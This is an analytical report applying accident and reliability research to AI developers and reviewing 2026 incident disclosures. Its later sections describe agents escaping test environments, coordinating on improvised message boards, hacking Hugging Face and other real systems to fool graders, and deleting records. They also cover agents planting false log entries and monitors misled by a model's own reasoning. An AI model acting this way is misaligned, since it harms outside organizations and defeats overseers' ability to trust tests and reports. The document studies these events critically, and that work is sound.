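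People are part of the system too, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) attributes some of the risk to the connections between the engineers who direct an agent, the software that checks its output, the monitoring and the company's policies. For example, a reviewer may come to approve an agent's code too readily. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to treating good test scores as proof of safety. A score describes only one component, and a system can fail even when its components work, as the Mars Polar Lander did.

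Coupling depends more on what the company is doing. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, proposed judging a system by how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how much people can see, how often they look, and how easily they can correct a mistake. Speed counts against developers on these measures. If an agent acts every two seconds and a supervisor checks once an hour, the agent takes 1,800 actions between checks, and a thousand such agents take 1.8 million.

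AI developers benefit from slack, because engineers can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, or replace a faulty model with the previous version. Officers at NORAD could not pause a missile, and the operators at Three Mile Island could not switch off the heat in the fuel. But Williams and Yampolskiy rate a system as easy to correct only if people can turn the AI off without disrupting everything around it, or if a backup can quickly take over. Meeting that standard becomes harder as engineers and customers come to depend on agents.

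A rough placement, which others could dispute, looks like this:

| Activity | Interactions | Coupling | Reason for the coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with no outside access | Complex | Loose | Engineers can stop and go back to a saved copy |
| Answering the public's questions | Complex | Fairly loose | The company can restore an older model, but people may already have acted on a bad answer |
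| Agents changing the company's own software | Complex | Medium | Errors spread fast, though engineers can undo many of them |
| Agents with access to other people's systems | Complex | Tight | Nobody can take back leaked data or a completed payment |

The same company therefore belongs in more than one place on the chart, and its position changes as it gives its models more access. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a short summary of work by researchers at Stanford and Milan, describes language models as complex but not closely coupled to other systems until OpenAI began supporting plug-ins, which connect a model to outside services.

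Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, goes further. He thinks we should expect "inevitable normal AI accidents" because agents are fast and modern technology is interconnected. His argument is persuasive for agents at work throughout the economy, which are its main subject, but weaker for a model still in training on isolated computers.

Some people use Perrow's term "normal accident" more loosely than he did by 2012. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* applies it to a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known control methods would have prevented the attack. If they are right, it was not a normal accident under Perrow's strict 2012 definition, which requires that everyone tried very hard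 to be safe.

### The conditions for high reliability

The computer scientist Dietterich (2018) applied the Berkeley work to AI early, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that in high-risk uses the AI and the people around it must together form a high-reliability organization. He recommended that engineers combine varied models, so that no single model's errors decide the outcome, and build AI that monitors the human team for signs such as overconfidence and can halt operations. Sagan would presumably worry that the monitoring AI could also be wrong.

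Dietterich also advised against deploying AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but also produced 2,451 false alarms, 91 per cent of all alarms. He thought officers could manage this if they had time to check every alarm, but that an officer wearing a face-recognition camera in a gunfight would not have time.

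He was writing about organizations that use AI. Companies that develop AI fail the first of the Berkeley conditions, near-complete technical knowledge. Researchers are trying to explain what happens inside models, but Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a wrong explanation can do harm. At Three Mile Island, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion.

Developers do not meet the condition of slowly changing technology either. They replace their models within months, so what staff learn about one model may not hold for the next. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. No frontier developer is much more than a decade old.

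*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that aircraft carriers, power plants and hospitals get much quicker feedback than AI researchers do. It suggests that designing new aircraft might be a closer parallel. It also cites a report that one hospital programme reduced serious safety events to zero over nine years, a figure the essay's author found hard to believe. Even if the figure is right, nine years is a long time for AI developers, who replace their main product every few months.

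Companies probably get feedback about agents' everyday errors faster now than when the essay appeared, because they run so many agents, but they don't get feedback about rare disasters any faster.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether everyone at an AI developer agrees to put safety first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored what 12 companies had written about managing severe risks. Eight scored 10 per cent or lower for risk culture, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 arguably made the strongest commitments to letting staff speak up. However, a company may score low only because it did not write its culture down, and it can score high without changing much.

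In a 2023 follow-up, *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, the LessWrong author described his conversations with researchers and middle managers at AI companies. They seemed to feel less urgency than he did about having concrete plans for stopping dangerous work. He guessed that organizational soundness was among their top seven priorities, and he thought it had to be in the top three. These are one man's impressions, but they do not suggest the agreement that La Porte and Consolini described.

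Resources are a mixed case. The main developers employ substantial safety teams, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. The Navy, though, needed experienced chiefs and enough time at sea. A company with the money for more computers still cannot have years of experience with a model it finished last month.

Kapoor and Narayanan call the public reaction to the 2026 incidents fierce, although the harm was relatively small. Temple, commenting on LessWrong, argued that outside rules shape how a company handles risk internally, because fines and public embarrassment give managers a reason to care. But the public can scrutinize only what it can see, and Barkett and colleagues note that the expertise needed to judge frontier models accumulates inside the companies that build them.

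No AI developer meets these conditions for a high-reliability organization in the Berkeley sense, so the good record of aircraft carriers is little evidence of how safe AI companies are. Developers could still adopt some of the carriers' practices, such as giving any engineer the right to stop an agent, which has little downside when stopping is safe.

### Drift before an accident

Barkett and colleagues think that developers may already be drifting towards failure. They use Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of safety norms as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. From the *Challenger* launch, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, they draw four mechanisms and look for each in AI companies:

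- **Production pressure:** competition makes safety tests look like delays, so those who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous.
- **False assurance from prior success:** staff treat earlier releases that went well as evidence that the next will too.
- **Structural secrecy:** safety researchers, product teams and leaders work apart, and warnings may not reach the people who decide.
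- **Erosion of independent oversight:** companies write, apply and enforce the rules meant to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees did safety analysis that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

The second mechanism matters because, by the same arithmetic as for the nuclear record, 20 releases without a catastrophe would rule out only a chance of catastrophe above about 14 per cent per release. That chance probably isn't constant, since each model can do more than the last. Barkett and colleagues therefore want new evidence of safety for every generation of models.

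Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their analogy. The full evidence for this kind of drift exists only after a disaster, so they can show only that present conditions are consistent with it. Departures by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether an odd result from a model is a warning or ordinary behaviour. People at AI companies are also far more aware of the danger than those at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. The cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

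One proposed test is to look at what prompts companies to change their safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety information. If they are drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive. This is a good idea, but rival releases and new safety findings may come so close together that a researcher could not tell which had prompted a change.

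Kroll and colleagues are more confident that the old lessons apply, and reject the view that AI is too novel for existing safety science. They say the preconditions for disaster which that science identifies, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news", are already widespread in information technology. They also dispute the idea that famous disasters were unforeseeable, because people usually knew of the hazards and did not act. This explanation is closer to Sagan's than to Perrow's.

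This literature relies largely on analogy and published documents. Barkett and colleagues leave empirical study of developers to future work, and nobody they cite spent weeks inside an AI company as the Berkeley group did aboard ship. The LessWrong author spent a couple of months trying to learn why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not emphasize high reliability more, and his efforts "petered out". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors ask whether a company has a safety policy and whether its staff actively look for hidden faults. Auditors who asked about the staff would face the same problem as the reviewers who missed the cheating at Malmstrom.

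### How developers differ from nuclear forces

Company secrets are not state secrets, so former staff of AI developers have had a freedom to speak that missile officers who knew about Malmstrom in 1962 did not. Barkett and colleagues list Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders among the staff who left frontier developers and, within a few years of the events, publicly described what they had seen. Mint's *AI race* reports that a growing number of researchers inside the companies are now warning of "existential" dangers, and that Anthropic mentioned such dangers to investors in its prospectus. People who leave unhappy are more likely to speak than those who stay, so their accounts need checking against documents, which companies can still withhold.

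AI incidents are also far more common than bomber crashes and have so far been much less harmful. Kapoor and Narayanan see an advantage in this, because the agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still poor at hiding it. The Foundation for American Innovation calls accidents of this kind a gift, provided that people can work out what happened. But Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Frequent incidents give people more to learn from, but people can also get used to them.

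Engineers can also rerun tests, whereas NORAD could never get its chip to fail again. If an agent completes a task 3,000 times without a dangerous action, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. But if customers run the task a million times a day, that rate would still allow up to a thousand dangerous actions daily.

Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so repeating the test may only repeat the deception. A faulty chip does not pose this problem. Independent checks would help, but they seem to be rare. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten AI safety papers, none cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim. One person coded the sample, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

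Like AI developers, the Strategic Air Command had a rival, and it used that rival to justify keeping armed bombers in the air. AI companies face pressure from one another as well as from abroad. The newsletter article *Profitable Panic* reports that when OpenAI paused training of its frontier models in 2026, it kept its commercial products running and moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to safety monitoring. Mark Chen, who leads its research, said that the company would not "take ourselves far off the frontier". The pause shows that the slack exists, but Chen's remark suggests that a company may be willing to use little of it.

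Jackson thinks competition need not work against safety. A company or country that reaches advanced AI second but has fewer costly accidents may end up ahead, because it keeps more of the benefits. This would give managers a selfish reason to be careful, but only if the company that causes an accident also pays for it. Kapoor and Narayanan want lawmakers to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Without such a rule, others could pay much of the cost.

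## What AI developers say about their own incidents

AI developers also write after-action reports, and they have published several within weeks of the event. Readers can therefore compare a company's first explanation with its later ones, whereas historians waited years for the nuclear records of 1962. The companies still choose what to publish, so the reports reflect how candid they are as well as what went wrong.

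### Explanations from 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's standing instructions and bypassed the review process. The company blamed an unnamed individual, but its remedies were aimed at weaknesses in its own procedures and included publishing the instructions and adding checks on changes to them.

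OpenAI was more frank about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. It then explained that its automated tests and trials with users had looked good, while some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised that such doubts could block future releases even if nobody could measure the problem.

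In September 2025 Anthropic explained why some answers from its model Claude had been worse for several weeks. Three faults in the systems that run the model had overlapped, so different users saw different symptoms and engineers struggled to find the causes. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, and the company began investigating because users kept complaining.

Customers could see all three failures, so the companies had to explain them quickly. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests and training, which the public could not see.

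### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

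In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and mentioned no earlier warnings. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a longer history:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents that should have been working alone exchanged information. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
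- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board during ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** the shared software service that hosted the message board had failed the night before, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used.
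- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** agents reached the internet again by another route and set up a new message board.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a new alert.

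The leaders who handled the failure of 5 July either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. This looks like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The people who understood the message board and the people who could stop the tests were in different parts of the company, so this could have happened without anyone hiding anything.

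OpenAI's fix was also narrow, as NORAD's had been in June 1980. It closed one route, and agents found another within a day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI published two versions of its conclusion on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead and adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated the warnings contributed to the incident. The difference may be accidental, but a company that expects legal claims has a reason to prefer "could", and the outside experts on the response, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

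OpenAI also called the event an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. The Air Force had similarly called the Minot flight an isolated mistake, and OpenAI's label is about as hard to reconcile with its own evidence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with no legitimate way to succeed has more reason to look for an illegitimate one, and OpenAI admits that it cannot make sure every training task is solvable. It also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during the training of the model that drove the attack. Training rewarded some of these attempts, so it probably encouraged them.

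In its August report, OpenAI also corrected its July claim that the agents were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It found that most already had the answer, and that some kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had got it. Others had drifted from their own tasks to helping the group, and a few refused to take part.

OpenAI says in the report that the monitoring it has since deployed, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI also says that it improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight. A monitor adjusted after an incident should be able to recognize that incident, so this result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next one.

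Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the decision of 27 June and the response of 5 July, when people, not agents, made the mistakes.

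### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. It reported the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. The tests came from a contractor, Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

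Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", in which software engineers explain a failure without accusing individuals so that people will report the next one. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also listed several ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's, although a blameless post-mortem does not need that comparison.

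When a nuclear plant or an air base has an accident, blaming the operator protects the owner. An AI developer has the opposite incentive when its model is the operator, because the model is also its product. A configuration error at a contractor is embarrassing but easy to fix, whereas a model that knowingly attacks real companies gives customers a reason not to buy it. Anthropic's first explanation was therefore also the one that did it the least commercial harm.

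In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It had based the explanation on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation. It now said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the recorded tests and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, still took offensive actions when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly.

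The reruns also undermined the July report's most encouraging finding, that one internal research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic had listed this among its reasons for "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and controls, with more work on alignment, could overcome this type of risk. When researchers reran the event, the model continued the attack in most cases, so Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

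Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. The July report described the most serious intrusion as the theft of credentials and access to a database. The September assessment adds that the model deleted records.

This is the clearest sign of learning in any of these reports, because Anthropic replaced a convenient explanation with a damaging one and described the experiments that had changed its mind. But Anthropic had agreed to let METR read the records, and the company found the overlooked test runs while assembling the material for METR. The prospect of an outside reader seems to have improved the company's own work, as one would expect from the earlier example of the crew deciding whether to report.

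### How long the companies took

The companies named different causes and took very different amounts of time to report:

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected or the public | Who made it public first | Cause the company named | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's "white genocide" answers (xAI) | 14 May 2025 | Within a day | 15 May | Users | A person | Instructions published, more checks on changes |
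| Flattering GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | 25 April 2025 | Within days | Within days | Users | Its own decision to release | Doubts about behaviour can block a release |
| Worse answers from Claude (Anthropic) | From August 2025 | Began investigating in late August | September | Users | Three technical faults | Better tests and tools for finding faults |
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | Warnings from late May, link made on 20 July | 20–21 July | Hugging Face | The models, missing safeguards and weak escalation | Training paused, more monitoring, new rules for stopping tests |
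| Medicare portal intrusion (OpenAI) | June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister | The model, with the delay blamed on staff wanting more facts | Immediate notification, live alarms |
| Four intrusions (Anthropic) | From January 2026 | 24 July for three, August for the fourth | From 27 July | Anthropic | A configuration error, and later the models too | Tests paused, new rules for contractors |

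The Medicare case had the longest delay between a company learning of an incident and reporting it. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but wrote to the Australian government only on 10 September, 29 days later. OpenAI had therefore known about the intrusion for at least two weeks when it published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August.

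OpenAI sent the message to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He gave two reasons for the delay. The company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and its staff had thought of the matter as "a technical situation" to raise with technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Both reasons are believable, and NORAD's engineers also spent months trying to determine a cause.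 But a security agency can start protecting itself before all the facts are known, and Kwon conceded that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI had not reported it. The company deserves credit for that, since it could probably have kept quiet. By then it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It had also told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. One quick report, made in the week before a hearing, is weak evidence that the company now reports incidents quickly as a habit, but it is what the company had promised.

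Anthropic, by contrast, took far longer to find the three incidents than to report them. Within three days of finding them, it told its contractor and the affected organizations it could reach. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The fourth incident turned out to be older still. Prompt disclosure is a poor measure of safety if a company seldom looks for incidents.

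### Ratings that companies give themselves

Before anything goes wrong, developers also publish judgements of how dangerous their systems are. A system card, released with a new model, describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

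In that edition Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A company that wanted only to reassure people would not have done so. But the terms have no agreed numerical meaning, so a reader cannot tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic published the new rating on 14 August, when it was still publicly describing the intrusions as mainly an operational failure.

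A rating also depends on safeguards that the raters assume are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. When it rated its risks in February 2026, the filters had been off for nine months and no one had noticed. The Joint Chiefs made a similar mistake about bombs in 1958.

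Tests can also stop being informative. Anthropic rates the risk from models that automate AI research as "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentator's reading, notes that models now score close to the maximum on the best tests for this risk. The perfect exam scores at Malmstrom had a different cause, but they also left the people reading them unable to tell good from better.

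System cards can also miss risks from internal models, because developers publish the cards when they release a model. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had described mild versions of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, but it admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Both companies now promise wider testing, and OpenAI says its tests will cover models used only inside the company.

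Developers now use their own models for much of the checking. After the first four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review them, so using a model was reasonable and perhaps unavoidable. OpenAI says its review of past incidents costs more than $500,000 a day in computing.

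A reviewer may share a weakness with the system it reviews. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed it because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation in which nobody could be harmed. This is a common-mode failure, in which one bad argument defeats both the model and its safeguard. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour, so a mixture of checks is safer than several copies of the same check.

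Anthropic's large search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad, but it could still have missed some. A search that missed half of all such incidents would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and these four were probably among the easier ones to find, because Anthropic had already found them.

### Pauses as a remedy

AI developers have been quicker to pause after an incident than Strategic Air Command was to end its armed flights. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first worrying records, and later paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. OpenAI stopped all work with the model behind most of the attack by 25 July. It then paused the later stage of training, in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. At the end of August its largest planned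 training run was still on hold. OpenAI says this came at "significant cost" but gives no figure.

These pauses are evidence of learning, because the companies gave something up to make them and the pauses covered more than the particular fault. They are also easier to make than a pause in a nuclear alert. The companies decided when to start again and what counted as ready. OpenAI resumed its July tests within two days, which was too soon.

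Anthropic had made some of its changes before any of these incidents became known. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company undid three days of one model's training in February, after the model showed signs of learning to fool its graders. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring. High-reliability researchers would call this preoccupation with failure.

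According to the same post, human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The spring security work also overlooked tests, especially those run by contractors, where the intrusions happened. Anthropic had been relying largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, to keep the models off the internet.

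The company's new rules for contractors are broader than the fault that prompted them. Contractors must verify that the environment is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits, and confirm that the task has a solution. The last requirement would also have removed one cause of the Hugging Face attack, which affected a different company.

OpenAI's most useful remedy may be its new rule for the most severe alerts, which expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule reverses that burden of proof, which Barkett and colleagues blame on production pressure. They also recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and escalate them outside the chain of command that is under pressure to deliver. OpenAI promises clearer rules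 on who can stop a run, but it has not said that someone outside that chain must answer objections.

The new rule also depends on how a company classifies an alert. OpenAI was still defining severity when it published its plan, and the people on duty in June did not think they were looking at a severe event.

### Near-misses that stay inside the company

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so, which includes near-misses. By that definition, OpenAI had at least two near-misses, in late May and late June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The public learned about them only because a later event harmed someone else. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have recorded a fault in an internal service, repaired it and had no reason to tell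 anyone.

Nobody can say how many such events other companies have had. Wei and Heim find that the existing public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to learn from them, and that companies have contributed little. Wei and Heim also explain that a single reporting system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a penalty have a reason to leave things out. The published post-mortems are supposed to serve both purposes, by helping engineers elsewhere and by satisfying customers, lawmakers and possibly judges.

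Counting published incidents would be a bad way to compare developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published the most detail, would look worst, while a company that never searched its records would look clean. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of records and found no intrusions into Australian government sites. That statement is better evidence than silence, but the company's first search in July had also seemed complete.

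## Outside investigation and legal reporting of AI incidents

Anthropic found its fourth intrusion while it was preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and let outsiders publish their own account of what its agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total between late July and mid-August 2026.

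### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the three researchers' access in detail. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The researchers also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

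OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. The researchers checked this set by tracing 100 random messages to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that it covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

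OpenAI also had much influence over what the outside researchers could investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives only 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read came from that week. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. How well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage went, and how OpenAI had handled the incident were out of scope. The researchers therefore had no mandate to examine the on-call staff's decision of 27 June to let the test continue, although it fell within the dates.

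OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, and it limited the researchers to thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR also admits it worried that a harsh review might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its findings. The Berkeley researchers had a similar reason to avoid criticizing the Navy harshly.

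Barkett and colleagues would prefer a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. It is independent of both the airlines and their regulator, and it publishes its findings in full. By that standard, the review's funding was independent, apart from the free model access, but its scope was not, and neither was its access, which OpenAI could have refused.

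### What the agents were trying to do

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks with no permitted solution, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. Like OpenAI, the researchers found that agents wrongly expected the automated grader to check how they got the answers. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

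Of 100 sampled agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions. Another agent had directly assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have more than one motive, and the researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely.

One agent coordinated much of the earlier work on cheating and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It had other agents recruit those running out of time for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks but give the rest useful information. No single agent could have run some of these experiments, because an agent stops when it submits its answer. This is strong evidence of interactive complexity, since testing one agent would not have revealed what hundreds could do together.

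At least 96 of the records contained false entries that agents had inserted deliberately. All the false entries the researchers saw were small, obvious trials. In Redwood's summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is mildly reassuring, but people also rely on such records to find out what an agent did.

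OpenAI's account agrees with the reviewers' on most of the events and differs mainly in emphasis. The introduction to OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. The reviewers found that by the time the agents took those actions, nearly all their effort was going into getting credit for cheating, and OpenAI concedes much of this later in its report. Forlini noticed that OpenAI did not publish the agents' instructions. The reviewers partly filled this gap with METR's account that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified flaw.

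OpenAI is the only source on how the behaviour began. It traces the message board to training tasks in May that depended on files the agents could not reach, which led one agent to leave a note asking others for help. The reviewers' terms did not allow them to investigate the training. The reviewers mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cite an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

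Over six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read about 72 very long records a day. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software as a harmless one. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Outside investigators who take no money from the company they investigate can therefore still share a weakness with it.

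### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent it, and outside testers have usually examined finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to do embedded evaluations, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because OpenAI never meant to release the internal prototype behind most of the attack.

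In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Readers could then see which claims the evaluators had tested, so the work would be easier to judge than a general statement of confidence.

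Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it has started giving a METR team employee-level access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. It also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The METR team has six people, which one security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thinks is far too few. He says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that anything the six do not reach will go unreviewed.

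Accenture is in a more awkward position because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

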